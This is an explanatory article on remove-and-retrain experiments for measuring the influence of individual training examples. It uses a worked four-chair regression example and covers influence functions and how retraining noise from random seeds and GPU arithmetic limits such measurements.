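# Removing training data and retraining: how well it measures the influence of examples, and why the results are noisy

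## What is a remove-and-retrain experiment, and why is it treated as the reference?

A machine-learning model is trained on a set of examples, which may be a few thousand labelled photographs or many billions of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, also called weights) until its outputs fit those examples well. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output of the trained model. The uses listed in *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) include detecting wrong labels, selecting better data and compensating copyright holders. The most direct way to assess one example's contribution is a remove-and-retrain experiment, in which researchers take the example out, train the model again and see what changes.

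The loss is a number for how wrong the model is on one example. It is close to zero for a good answer and larger for a worse one, and training lowers the average loss over the training set. The query is the input whose prediction someone wants explained. The model usually did not see the query in training, in which case the query's loss is called a test loss. The readout is whatever number the experimenter records on the query, such as the loss or the log-odds of the correct class. Training a neural network involves random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the examples, and the seed is the number that fixes them.

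Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, posed the underlying question as a counterfactual: what would the model have predicted if it had never had this training point? The leave-one-out effect turns the question into a subtraction. For a training example *z* and a query *q*,

$$\text{effect of } z \text{ on } q \;=\; L(q;\ \text{model trained without } z)\;-\;L(q;\ \text{model trained on all the data}).$$

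If removing *z* raises the loss on the query, the effect is positive and *z* was helpful; if the loss falls, the effect is negative and *z* was harmful. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, subtract in this order, as do most recent papers, but the order is worth checking. For readouts where higher is better, such as the probability of a correct answer, the order has to be reversed for positive to still mean helpful.

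A test with a similar name, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), deletes input features such as pixels but keeps every training example, so it doesn't measure the influence of examples. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes it as widely adopted.

### Four chairs

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A second-hand shop has four chairs that weigh 3, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kg and are 60, 85, 90 and 95 cm tall, respectively. The model is a straight line that predicts height from weight, and training means finding the line with the smallest total squared error. The slope is about 5.1 cm per kg when the model is trained on all four chairs, and 10 cm per kg when it is retrained without the lightest one.

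Now take as the query a chair that weighs 10 kg and is 100 cm tall, with the squared error as its loss. K and Søgaard remove only the light chair. Doing the same for each of the others takes five fits in all:

| Chair removed | Slope (cm per kg) | Predicted height of the query (cm) | Squared error | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.1 | 95.2 | 22.8 | – |
| 3 kg | 10.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | −22.8 |
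| 8.5 kg | 5.2 | 96.5 | 12.5 | −10.3 |
| 9 kg | 5.1 | 95.3 | 22.0 | −0.7 |
| 9.5 kg | 4.8 | 93.6 | 41.3 | +18.5 |

Removing the light chair lowers the squared error from about 22.8 to zero, so the chair was harmful for this query, even though nothing is wrong with it as a piece of data. Its effect depends on the query. Suppose the query were a stool of 4 kg and 65 cm. The line fitted to all the examples predicts 64.7 cm, while the line fitted without the light chair predicts 40 cm. Removing the chair now raises the squared error from 0.1 to 625, so the same chair is extremely helpful for the stool.

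The effect also depends on the rest of the training set. The 8.5 kg chair fits the 10-cm-per-kg pattern exactly, as the query does, but it is still harmful because, with the light chair present, it lowers the heavy end of the line. If we remove the light chair first, the 8.5 kg chair has exactly zero effect, since the two remaining chairs determine the same line without it.

Least squares has a single best line here and fitting it involves no randomness, so anyone who repeats the five fits gets the same five rows. But training a neural network with different seeds produces different models, and K and Søgaard found that leave-one-out effects measured from different starting weights hardly agree.

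### From Cook's distance to influence functions

The idea is much older than deep learning. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed judging each data point by deleting it, refitting, and measuring how far the fitted coefficients move relative to their statistical uncertainty. This measure is now known as Cook's distance. On its face it calls for *n* + 1 regressions on *n* data points, one with everything and one without each point. Cook showed that for linear regression a single fit is enough:

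$$D_i = \frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{v_i}{1-v_i}$$

Here *p* is the number of coefficients, and *t* is the distance by which the fitted line misses point *i*, in units of its standard error. The leverage, *v*, is between 0 and 1 and grows as the point's input values get further from those of the other points, which gives the point more pull on the line. A point therefore matters if the line misses it badly, if its input values are far from the others, or both.

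Cook's first example used annual American economic data from 1947 to 1962. The year with the largest standardised error was 1956, but deleting 1951 changed the fit much more, moving the estimate to the edge of its 35% confidence region. The year with the largest error was therefore not the most influential. The light chair is a more extreme case, because it pulls the line so far towards itself that the line misses it by only 0.4 cm.

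For most models no exact shortcut exists, and Koh and Liang turned to an approximate one from the same statistical tradition, the influence function. Instead of deleting an example, one asks what happens when its weight in the training loss changes by a tiny amount, and then extrapolates to a full deletion. With the sign convention above, the predicted leave-one-out effect is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

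The formula reads most easily from the right. The gradient ∇L(*z*) records how the loss on the training example responds to a small change in each parameter, and so how hard that example was pulling on the parameters, and in which direction. Once the example is gone, the other examples pull the parameters to a new balance. *H*, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average training loss, meaning how steeply it climbs as the parameters leave their trained values; its inverse turns the missing pull into a distance, long where the loss is flat and short where it is steep. The query's gradient ∇L(*q*) then converts that movement into a change in the query's loss. (Koh and Liang's own score describes adding weight to an example, so it has the opposite sign.)

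The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss, and that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, with a single lowest point. Even when these assumptions hold, the extrapolation can be very inaccurate. For the light chair and the 10 kg query, the formula gives an effect of −0.6, while refitting gives −22.8, so the formula gets the sign right but underestimates the size by a factor of about 37. This happens because the formula uses the curvature of the full data set, and most of the curvature that constrained the slope is lost when the light chair is removed. Cook's exact result accounts for this loss through the factor 1 − *v*, which is about 0.014 for this chair.

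This failure also occurs outside the artificial case of the four chairs. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removals even for logistic regression, a simple, convex classifier, especially when the model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more.

Koh and Liang therefore checked the formula against retraining. They trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits and picked one test image that it misclassified. They took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on that image, in either direction, retrained without each one in turn, and compared the actual change in loss with the predicted one. The two matched closely. They then tried a small convolutional network, a kind of neural network for images, for which the formula's assumptions fail.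 To reduce the computation needed for retraining, they cut the training set to a tenth and the network to 2,616 parameters. Over the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

That result did a lot to make influence functions popular, but it is narrower than it looks. For the network, "retraining" meant starting from the weights already trained on all the data and continuing for 30,000 steps without the removed image. This shows how far a finished model drifts once an example stops contributing, rather than what a model would have become if it had never had the example. Koh and Liang also used the formula being tested to choose which images to remove, so the check provides little evidence about images it scored near zero. The published plots for the digit classifier and the network cover one query, although Koh and Liang report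 that the pattern held more broadly. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, point out that such small samples were normal because retraining takes so much computation; a later check by Guo and colleagues, for example, used ten queries.

### Why retraining judges the other methods

Hammoudeh and Lowd divide attribution methods into those that retrain the model on different subsets of the data and those that work from gradients. Deng and colleagues sort the efficient gradient-based methods into four families: influence functions, TracIn, representer point selection and TRAK. TracIn measures how well the gradients of a training example and the query line up at several points during training, and adds up the results. Representer point selection rewrites the network's output just before its final step as a weighted sum over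 training examples. TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection, which makes it practical to compare millions of them. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) computed reusable influence-function scores for a language model with 70 billion parameters over 3.8 million training examples.

These methods give every training example a score, but the scores alone don't show whether they are right. A training passage that resembles the query may have made no difference to the model's answer, and *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) stresses that attribution aims to identify causal influence, not overlap in wording. Researchers therefore compare the scores with the results of actual retraining. Deng and colleagues describe two standard measures for this. One is the correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out effects. The other,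 the linear datamodeling score, makes a similar comparison using models trained on random subsets of the data.

Retraining is treated as the reference mainly because it actually trains the model without the example, instead of approximating what would happen if we did. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that it makes no assumptions about the learning environment and applies to any class of model, whereas gradient-based methods rely on assumptions, some of which are known to fail for deep networks. They also note that laypeople can understand retraining. The 2026 paper *Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* still calls full retraining the ground-truth definition of influence, though it uses retraining only to validate a measure that takes less compute.

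According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), influence functions should agree well with retraining when the training objective is strongly convex, as in logistic regression with a penalty on large weights; the discrepancies appear in neural networks. Neural networks trained on the same data can differ, so the subtraction above doesn't define a single effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore say that for modern training one should repeat the runs and average over the randomness, which gives the expected leave-one-out effect. One full-data run and one removal run give a single noisy measurement of it. K and Søgaard go further and argue that leave-one-out effects should not serve as a gold standard for deep networks at all.

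### Three designs and their cost

Training a model takes far more compute than testing it on one more query, so the number of training runs is a natural measure of an experiment's compute. Experimenters use three designs, which need very different numbers of runs.

The simplest remove-and-retrain experiment removes one example at a time. If training were deterministic, *n* + 1 runs would give the effect of each of *n* training examples on any number of queries. When training is random, each removal has to be repeated. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) measure the effect on the probability of a correct answer. They calculate that an estimate with standard deviation σ takes about 1/σ² runs per example, or about *n*/σ² runs for the whole training set. With 50,000 examples and σ = 0.1, that is about five million runs.

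In practice, people test only a sample of the training examples. Li and colleagues chose a fixed set of 50 from 1,024 text sequences and used 50 seeds. For each seed, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example, which makes 50 × 51 = 2,550 runs of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The runs were paired, meaning that all runs with the same seed shared their starting weights and data order. Any batch that would have contained the removed example had seven examples instead of eight, which left the later batches unchanged. They could use the same models for all 487 queries.

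Removing a top-ranked group is a more practical test. An attribution method ranks the training examples for a query, the experimenter deletes the highest-ranked ones together and retrains, and a good ranking should hurt performance on that query more than a poor one. This takes at least one run per query and group, so the number of runs does not grow with the number of training examples, whereas it does for single deletions. But the runs are hard to reuse, because each query has its own ranking and each method produces a different one. Li and colleagues compared two methods on 10 queries, with four group sizes and three seeds, and removed the bottom of each ranking as well as the top. That comes to 480 removal runs on a corpus of 232,585 text blocks.

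The third design trains many models, each on a random subset of the data. Every example is absent from the training data of some models and present in that of the rest, so the difference between the two groups' average readouts estimates its influence. Because each run contributes to the estimate for every example, the total number of runs falls from about *n*/σ² to about 1/σ². *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) used this design, with 400 models, because single deletions would have needed a separate pair of models for each example, and one pair gives too weak a signal to be useful.

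Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models on each of two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 on the larger ImageNet. They trained each model on a random 70% of the data. Their error bound implies that 4,000 models are enough to estimate every example's effect on the probability of a correct answer to within about 0.035 (root-mean-square). Removing one example at a time would take tens of millions of training runs to reach that accuracy for 50,000 examples.

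In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) used this design with far more computing. They trained 300,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images. For each query, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts the readout from which images were in the half. This was feasible because one of their networks trains in 17 seconds on a single graphics processor, so an eight-processor machine can train about 40,000 a day.

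Random subsets provide this saving, but they measure something slightly different from the true leave-one-out effect. They give the average effect of an example when much of the other data is missing too, and an example can matter more when fewer similar ones remain to make up for its absence. Larger subsets bring the estimate closer to the leave-one-out effect but leave fewer models trained without any given example, which makes the estimate noisier. Feldman and Zhang chose subsets of 70% of the data as a rough balance.

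## Why does the same experiment give a different answer when it is repeated?

Two training runs on the same data usually end with different readouts. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) splits the readout on a query *q* into an average and a deviation from it:

$$f_q(S,\xi)=F_q(S)+\varepsilon_q(S,\xi)$$

Here *S* is the training set and ξ stands for all the random choices in one run. *F* is the readout averaged over those choices, and ε is the retraining noise, which averages zero. A remove-and-retrain experiment subtracts one such readout from another, so for a removed example *z* it returns

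$$\underbrace{F_q(S\setminus z)-F_q(S)}_{\text{expected leave-one-out effect}}\;+\;\underbrace{\varepsilon_q(S\setminus z,\xi')-\varepsilon_q(S,\xi)}_{\text{noise}}$$

Each repetition measures the same expected effect plus different noise. If the effect is small, the noise can determine whether the example looks helpful or harmful. Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that the seed alone can significantly change an example's influence, but treat the seed as fixed to keep their notation readable.

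### Where the randomness enters

Training starts from small random weights, because units that start identical would receive identical updates and never learn different things. Each training step then uses a small batch of examples, and the seed determines which examples share a batch and when that batch is used. For language models, a new seed can even change the examples themselves. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software used to train the Pythia models shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of 2,049 tokens (words or pieces of words), so each seed produces sequences that no other run contains.

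Many training recipes deliberately add randomness to keep the model from fitting the training set too closely. Data augmentation flips or crops each image at random, and dropout switches off a random part of the network at each step.

The least visible source of variation is arithmetic. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into parts and may add the partial results in whatever order they are ready. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one operation in cuDNN, a widely used GPU library. Setting a random seed does not control this variation. An experimenter can only switch it off, which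 made the operations roughly 15% slower in that study.

Leave-one-out effects can also change with the batch size, the learning rate (the size of each step) and the number of passes through the data. Experimenters choose these settings rather than leaving them to chance, but another laboratory may choose differently.

A reported "variation across seeds" may also leave out some sources of randomness. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) describes a pipeline for training vision-language models in which the seed controlled the starting weights and dropout but not the data shuffling. All three runs in each group therefore used the data in the same order, and the paper presents their spread as a lower bound.

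It would be natural to expect each source to add its own share of the variance. Summers and Dinneen tested this on CIFAR-10 with a 14-layer image classifier that gets about 90% of the test images right. They varied one source at a time, kept the others fixed, and trained 100 models for each:

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Standard deviation of average test loss | Test images on which two runs disagree |
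|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 0.0074 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 0.0082 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 0.0072 | 10.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 0.22 | 0.0083 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 0.0072 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 0.0068 | 10.6% |

Each source of randomness alone produces about as much variation as all of them together, so their contributions can't be added to get the total. Rounding order on the GPU, for example, affects the results about as much as a new set of starting weights. The same pattern appeared in a small language model.

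Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, used 4,000 runs per condition to confirm that one source of randomness can produce almost as much variation as all sources together, but only when training is long. After 64 epochs (passes through the data), the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.158 points when only the starting weights varied and 0.160 when everything varied. After one epoch, varying any single source gave 25 to 40% less variance than varying all of them.

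A more recent measurement on a language model with 300 million parameters looks similar. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order vary, 0.0076 when only the weights vary, and 0.0072 when only the order varies. If the two contributions were independent, varying both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. However, each condition had only five runs, so each measured figure could easily be off by a third.

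### How training amplifies a small difference

The last row of the table suggests a common cause, which is that training can amplify very small differences. Summers and Dinneen trained a network with every source of randomness fixed, then trained it again after changing one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that 32-bit numbers allow, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracies were 25.56% and 25.74% after one epoch, 31.12% and 33.45% after two, and 30.85% and 41.27% after three. Both reached about 90% by the end of training, but their average test losses were 0.352 and 0.343, and in repeated trials such pairs disagreed on about a tenth of the test images.

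The mechanism is easiest to follow one step at a time. Each step moves the weights downhill by the learning rate η times the gradient. Suppose two runs see the same batch but their weights differ by a tiny amount δ. Their gradients then differ slightly as well, by about *H*δ, where *H* is the curvature of the loss on that batch. After the step the difference is

$$\delta_{t+1}\approx(I-\eta H_t)\,\delta_t .$$

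In a direction with curvature *h*, the step multiplies the difference by 1 − η*h*. If the loss curves upwards moderately, this factor lies between −1 and 1 and the difference shrinks. If the loss curves downwards, as on top of a ridge, *h* is negative and the difference grows. The difference also grows when *h* exceeds 2/η, because the upward curve is then so sharp that the step overshoots.

A model with a single weight *w* is enough to show the consequence. Its loss, (*w*² − 1)²/4, has valleys at −1 and +1 and a ridge between them at zero. Two runs start at plus and minus 0.0000000005, with a learning rate of 0.1. Near the ridge, each step increases the distance between them by 10%. After 100 steps they are only about 0.00001 apart, but by step 250 one has settled at +1 and the other at −1. Near the bottom of a valley, each step instead shrinks a small difference by 20%, so the same disturbance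 would have vanished if it had come later.

The loss surface of a linear classifier with the usual loss has no ridges, and Summers and Dinneen found that one-bit changes altered none of these models' test predictions. The instability returned when they added a single hidden layer.

The toy model only roughly predicts the behaviour of real networks, which have millions of weights. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier up to a chosen step, copied it, disturbed the copy once, and continued training both on identical batches with no other randomness. Changing one weight at the start was enough to send the copy to a different basin, meaning that the training loss rises along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. The same disturbance had much less effect when it was made after only 0.5% of training. The distance between the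 runs did not grow exponentially, although repeated multiplication by a constant factor predicts that it would. Kwok and colleagues do not explain the actual growth rate.

They also checked whether the two networks differed only in the order of their units. Reordering the units to match did not remove the rise in loss, which suggests but doesn't prove that the networks had learned different functions.

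Summers and Dinneen found a much longer sensitive period. They kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs before introducing randomness, and the final accuracies varied almost as much as when the runs were random from the start. The results probably differ because their runs received new noise at every later step, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed each copy only once. Summers and Dinneen also measured the spread in accuracy, while Kwok and colleagues measured the rise in loss between networks.

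Kwok and colleagues made training less sensitive by using larger batches, a longer initial period of small steps, or wide, shallow networks, but combining the last two did not eliminate the sensitivity. Starting from a pre-trained network helped orders of magnitude more. This is encouraging for experiments that remove examples only from the fine-tuning data (the smaller set used to adapt a pre-trained model), though longer pre-training made the fine-tuning of some language models less stable.

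### Deleting an example disturbs training too

If an experimenter fixes every seed and turns off GPU arithmetic that varies between runs, repeating a run produces exactly the same network. A remove-and-retrain experiment is still noisy, because the deletion itself makes training diverge from the original run.

Removing one training example can change every batch. If twelve examples are split into batches 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12, deleting example 2 and moving the others up changes the batches to 1, 3, 4, 5, then 6–9, then 10–12. In the next epoch, the program shuffles eleven examples instead of twelve, so the same seed can produce a completely different order. When text is packed into sequences, removing one document also moves the cuts between all the later sequences. With a fixed number of epochs, less data can also mean fewer training steps. Li and colleagues note that their comparisons between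 full-data models and models trained without large groups of examples include this effect.

Careful experimenters stop the batches from shifting. As described earlier, Li and colleagues left a gap in the removed example's own batch. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) instead keeps the example in the data and subtracts 1/*n* of its loss at every training step, where *n* is the number of training examples. With batches of size *b*, the example enters one batch per epoch with weight 1/*b*. The *n*/*b* subtractions in an epoch also total 1/*b*, so the two roughly cancel.

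Both methods keep the other examples in place, but they can't stop training from amplifying small differences. In a batch of eight, leaving out one example changes that step's gradient by roughly an eighth, which is far larger than a change to one bit of one weight. Jordan observed that changing only the first batch made two runs diverge about as much as slightly altering one starting weight. After 128 epochs, networks that differed in one altered weight disagreed on 5.14% of test images, and networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19%.

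A result can be reproducible and still be arbitrary, because an example that consistently appears helpful with one seed may consistently appear harmful with another. Pairing the runs with and without the example can cancel some of the noise, but only to the extent that the two runs stay similar despite the deletion.

### Do two seeds agree on which examples matter?

K and Søgaard tested this directly in 2021, on two tasks small enough that they could remove each training example in turn and retrain. The first was to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, using 1,000 training images. The second was to tell the letters A and B apart in CoMNIST, a collection of handwritten Cyrillic and Latin letters, using about 800 training images. They trained a small convolutional network, which reached 95 to 100% accuracy, and used 200 test images per task as queries.

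For each query, they computed the leave-one-out effect of every training example, using the same starting weights for the full-data run and the removal runs. They then repeated this with other starting weights while keeping the data order fixed. Four sets of starting weights gave six pairs of results to compare. Further experiments varied only the data order or only the batch size. The table gives averages over queries and pairs. The Pearson correlation compares the sizes of the effects, and the Spearman correlation compares their ranks.

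| What differed | Task | Pearson | Spearman | Shared members of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | MNIST | 0.043 | 0.037 | 18.8% |
| Starting weights | CoMNIST | 0.008 | 0.004 | 11.6% |
| Data order | MNIST | 0.112 | 0.046 | 16.6% |
| Data order | CoMNIST | 0.004 | 0.005 | 10.3% |
| Batch size | MNIST | 0.147 | 0.116 | 27.4% |
| Batch size | CoMNIST | 0.014 | 0.016 | 13.2% |

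A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and these are close to zero. The last column matters most to someone who wants a list of the most influential examples. Two random lists, each containing a tenth of the data, would share 10% of their members on average. On MNIST, two lists of 100 examples from different starting weights shared about 19, compared with 10 expected by chance. On CoMNIST, two lists of 80 shared about nine, compared with eight expected by chance. Someone who used such a list to explain a prediction would therefore get a mostly different explanation with another seed.

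Unlike changing the seed, changing the batch size could change the expected effects. But the correlations in the batch-size rows are no lower than those across seeds, so noise alone could explain them.

K and Søgaard also averaged the effects over 20 models and compared the result with the average over 20 others. On MNIST the Pearson correlation rose to 0.595, from 0.238 for single pairs of models. The Spearman correlation reached only 0.130, so the improvement probably came from a few examples with large effects. On CoMNIST the correlations stayed within 0.01 of zero even after averaging. The single-pair figure of 0.238, from 50 pairs that differed in both starting weights and data order, is well above the 0.043 and 0.112 in the table. Pearson correlations depend heavily on a few extreme values, so the exact numbers from six pairs are not very reliable, though the general picture is clear.

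This instability is part of why K and Søgaard reject leave-one-out effects as a gold standard for deep networks. Their data better support the weaker claim that comparing one full-data run with one removal run reveals very little about an ordinary example's influence. Both tasks are also easy, with hundreds of similar images per class, so most expected effects are probably too close to zero to produce similar results across the two seeds. A training set with a few rare and decisive examples might give more consistent results.

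### Stable averages, unstable predictions

Jordan's study explains how retrained networks can disagree in this way and still reach about the same accuracy. He trained a 9-layer network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, for 64 epochs each, changing only the seed. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

To test whether runs with higher accuracy were better models, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their advantage came almost entirely from which images happened to be in the test set. Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary by only 0.033 points between runs, or about a twentieth of the variance measured on the test set.

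The individual predictions behave roughly like independent, biased coin flips. One test image came out right in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. If the two were independent, both would be right in 21.97% of the runs, and the actual figure was 21.83%. If run *h* gets image *i* wrong with probability *e*ᵢ, independence implies that the accuracy on *n* images has variance

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i(1-e_i).$$

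For Jordan's networks this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149.

Averaging over thousands of images hides this noise, but training data attribution usually explains one query at a time. For the image that 36.2% of runs classify correctly, the standard deviation of correctness across runs is 48 percentage points, more than 300 times that of the overall accuracy. Hard images vary much more than easy ones, which nearly every run classifies correctly, and they include many of the misclassified images that people want to explain.

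*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* points out that noise can in principle be correlated across queries, because all queries share the same training run. Jordan found almost no such correlation in standard, fully trained image classifiers, but found strong correlations in other settings. Networks trained for only 4 epochs differed in real quality by about 0.52 points. Over 1,000 repetitions of fine-tuning on a small text task, real quality varied by 0.21 points for the language model BERT-base and by 2.08 points for its larger version. ImageNet classifiers were about equally good on ordinary photographs but varied much more on sketches, which differed from their training data.

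### Language models

Most of the image-classification studies above date from 2021 or 2023, and their networks are tiny by current standards. Since 2025, several groups have pre-trained language models repeatedly to measure how much results vary between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues released ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, except in two of the ten runs at the largest size, where the training loss spiked. If such a spike occurred in a run with an example removed, that example could look very important.

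The individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. Kappa between seeds was about 0.5 from roughly step 10,000 until the end of training. In principle, models with the same score can differ even more in their answers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two models that both score 60% but share only 20% of their predictions.

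Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models that were the same except for their random seeds, using five seeds. The models grew more alike at first, while they were learning little more than how common each word is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use context, each in its own way, so their predictions moved apart even as they all improved. Afterwards, the larger models slowly became more similar again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

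The trained models' predictions were fairly stable for frequent words and function words such as "the". The trained models differed more on rare words than the untrained ones, which all give every token about the same probability. This is a problem for attribution, because questions about where a model learned a name or an unusual fact tend to concern rare words.

In larger models, too, averages vary less between runs than details do. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens with eight different random seeds. Accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order stayed fixed, while perplexity, a measure based on average loss, was relatively stable.

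*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) separates two sources of uncertainty in an average validation loss, one from the seed and one from the limited number of validation texts. It estimates the uncertainty from the texts and subtracts it to isolate the uncertainty from the seed. When the target is the loss on a single query, there is nothing to subtract, because the query is not a sample from a larger set.

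Fine-tuning can be even noisier. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when one recipe was repeated with new seeds, the variation between runs on a fixed benchmark of 1,000 items was about twice the benchmark's sampling error of 3.4 points. Independent random variation on each item could not produce such a spread, so some of the runs were probably better models overall, as with Jordan's larger BERT.

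*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares ordinary training of a 3-billion-parameter model with training that begins on artificial symbol sequences, using three seeds for each. Beginning on the artificial sequences raised average benchmark scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, while the ordinary models' scores varied by 0.5 points across seeds. On a grammar test, where the ordinary models varied by 1.6 points, the measured effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. Its sign depended on the seed even though the experiment changed the whole training procedure, a much bigger intervention than removing one document.

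## How large is one example's effect compared with the noise?

A remove-and-retrain experiment can detect an example's effect only if the effect is large enough compared with the retraining noise. For an average example, the effect gets smaller as the training set grows. Suppose a model always predicts the mean of its *n* training values. Removing a value that lies 10 units from the mean changes the prediction by 10/(*n* − 1), which is about 0.1 with 100 examples and 0.001 with 10,000. The influence function also has a factor of 1/*n*, so if the gradients and the curvature stay about the same size as the data set grows, ten times as much data makes each predicted effect about ten times smaller.

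### When the effect shrinks as one over n

For some algorithms this scaling is a theorem. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, say that an algorithm has uniform stability β if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on any query by at most β. They call the algorithm stable if β falls as 1/*n*. They proved this for methods that minimise the average training loss plus a penalty, λ‖*f*‖², on the size of the fitted function *f*. Ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) is one such method. The bound is

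$$\beta\le\frac{\sigma^2\kappa^2}{2\lambda n}.$$

Here σ limits how fast the loss can change with the prediction, and κ limits the size of the inputs. Leaving out an example drops one term of weight 1/*n* from the training objective. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards in every direction, so removing that term can move the fitted function by at most κσ/(2λ*n*). The prediction on a query then changes by at most κ times that distance, and the loss by at most σ times the change in the prediction.

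The theorem requires a convex loss, and the bound falls as 1/*n* only if the penalty stays fixed as the data set grows. Weakening the penalty for larger data sets makes the bound fall more slowly. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm is deterministic and that its output doesn't depend on the order of the examples. Bousquet and Elisseeff add that their approach doesn't suit methods that only minimise the training error. Training a neural network usually breaks most of these conditions, so for neural networks the 1/*n* scaling is a rule of thumb about average examples.

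Another method that Bousquet and Elisseeff discuss, the *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier, shows the difference between an average example and an extreme one. It labels a query by a majority vote of the *k* training examples most similar to the query. With *n* training examples, the probability that removing a given one changes the answer to a random query is at most *k*/*n*, so the average effect shrinks as 1/*n*. But if *k* is 1, removing the most similar example can change the answer to a particular query, however large the data set is.

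None of these arguments implies that retraining noise shrinks. Jordan trained each network on 50,000 images, and the correctness of one hard test image still had a standard deviation of 48 percentage points between runs. Suppose the average training image changed the probability of a correct answer on that test image by one in 50,000, or 0.002 points. The noise in a single run would then be 24,000 times as large as the effect. More data can reduce noise, for instance by turning hard queries into easy ones, but the standard deviation would have to fall as fast as 1/*n* to match the shrinking effect. If it doesn't fall at all, doubling the data quadruples the noise-to-signal ratio for single removals, which compares variances.

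### A test of every pair on small data sets

Nguyen and colleagues compared the effect with the noise for every pair of a training image and a test image, which was feasible because their data sets were tiny. One had 150 training and 900 test images of three MNIST digits, or 135,000 pairs. The other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10, or 250,000 pairs. Their main network had two convolutional layers and fitted about 99% of the training images in each data set. It classified about 97% of the test digits correctly, but only about 37% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

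They removed an image by setting its weight in the loss to zero, which leaves the batches in place. They trained 10 times on each training set and saved the network after each of the last five epochs, so they could compare 50 models trained with the image and 50 trained without it. The ten runs had different starting weights in one version of the experiment, and the same starting weights but different batch orders in the other. Each version took 1,510 training runs for the digits and 5,010 for CIFAR-10.

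They then computed each pair's p-value, the probability of seeing an average difference at least this large if the true effect were zero. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. The table gives the average p-value over all pairs.

| Network | What varied between runs | MNIST, 150 images | CIFAR-10, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers | Starting weights | 0.331 | 0.692 |
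| Two convolutional layers | Batch order | 0.025 | 0.487 or 0.623 |
| Three convolutional layers | Reported inconsistently | 0.370 | 0.687 |
| Pre-trained vision transformer | Batch order | 0.786 | 0.777 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that starting weights cause more of the noise than batch order. The digit networks trained for only about 75 steps, which gave a different batch order little time to take effect. In long training, by contrast, each source of randomness alone produces about as much variation as all of them together.

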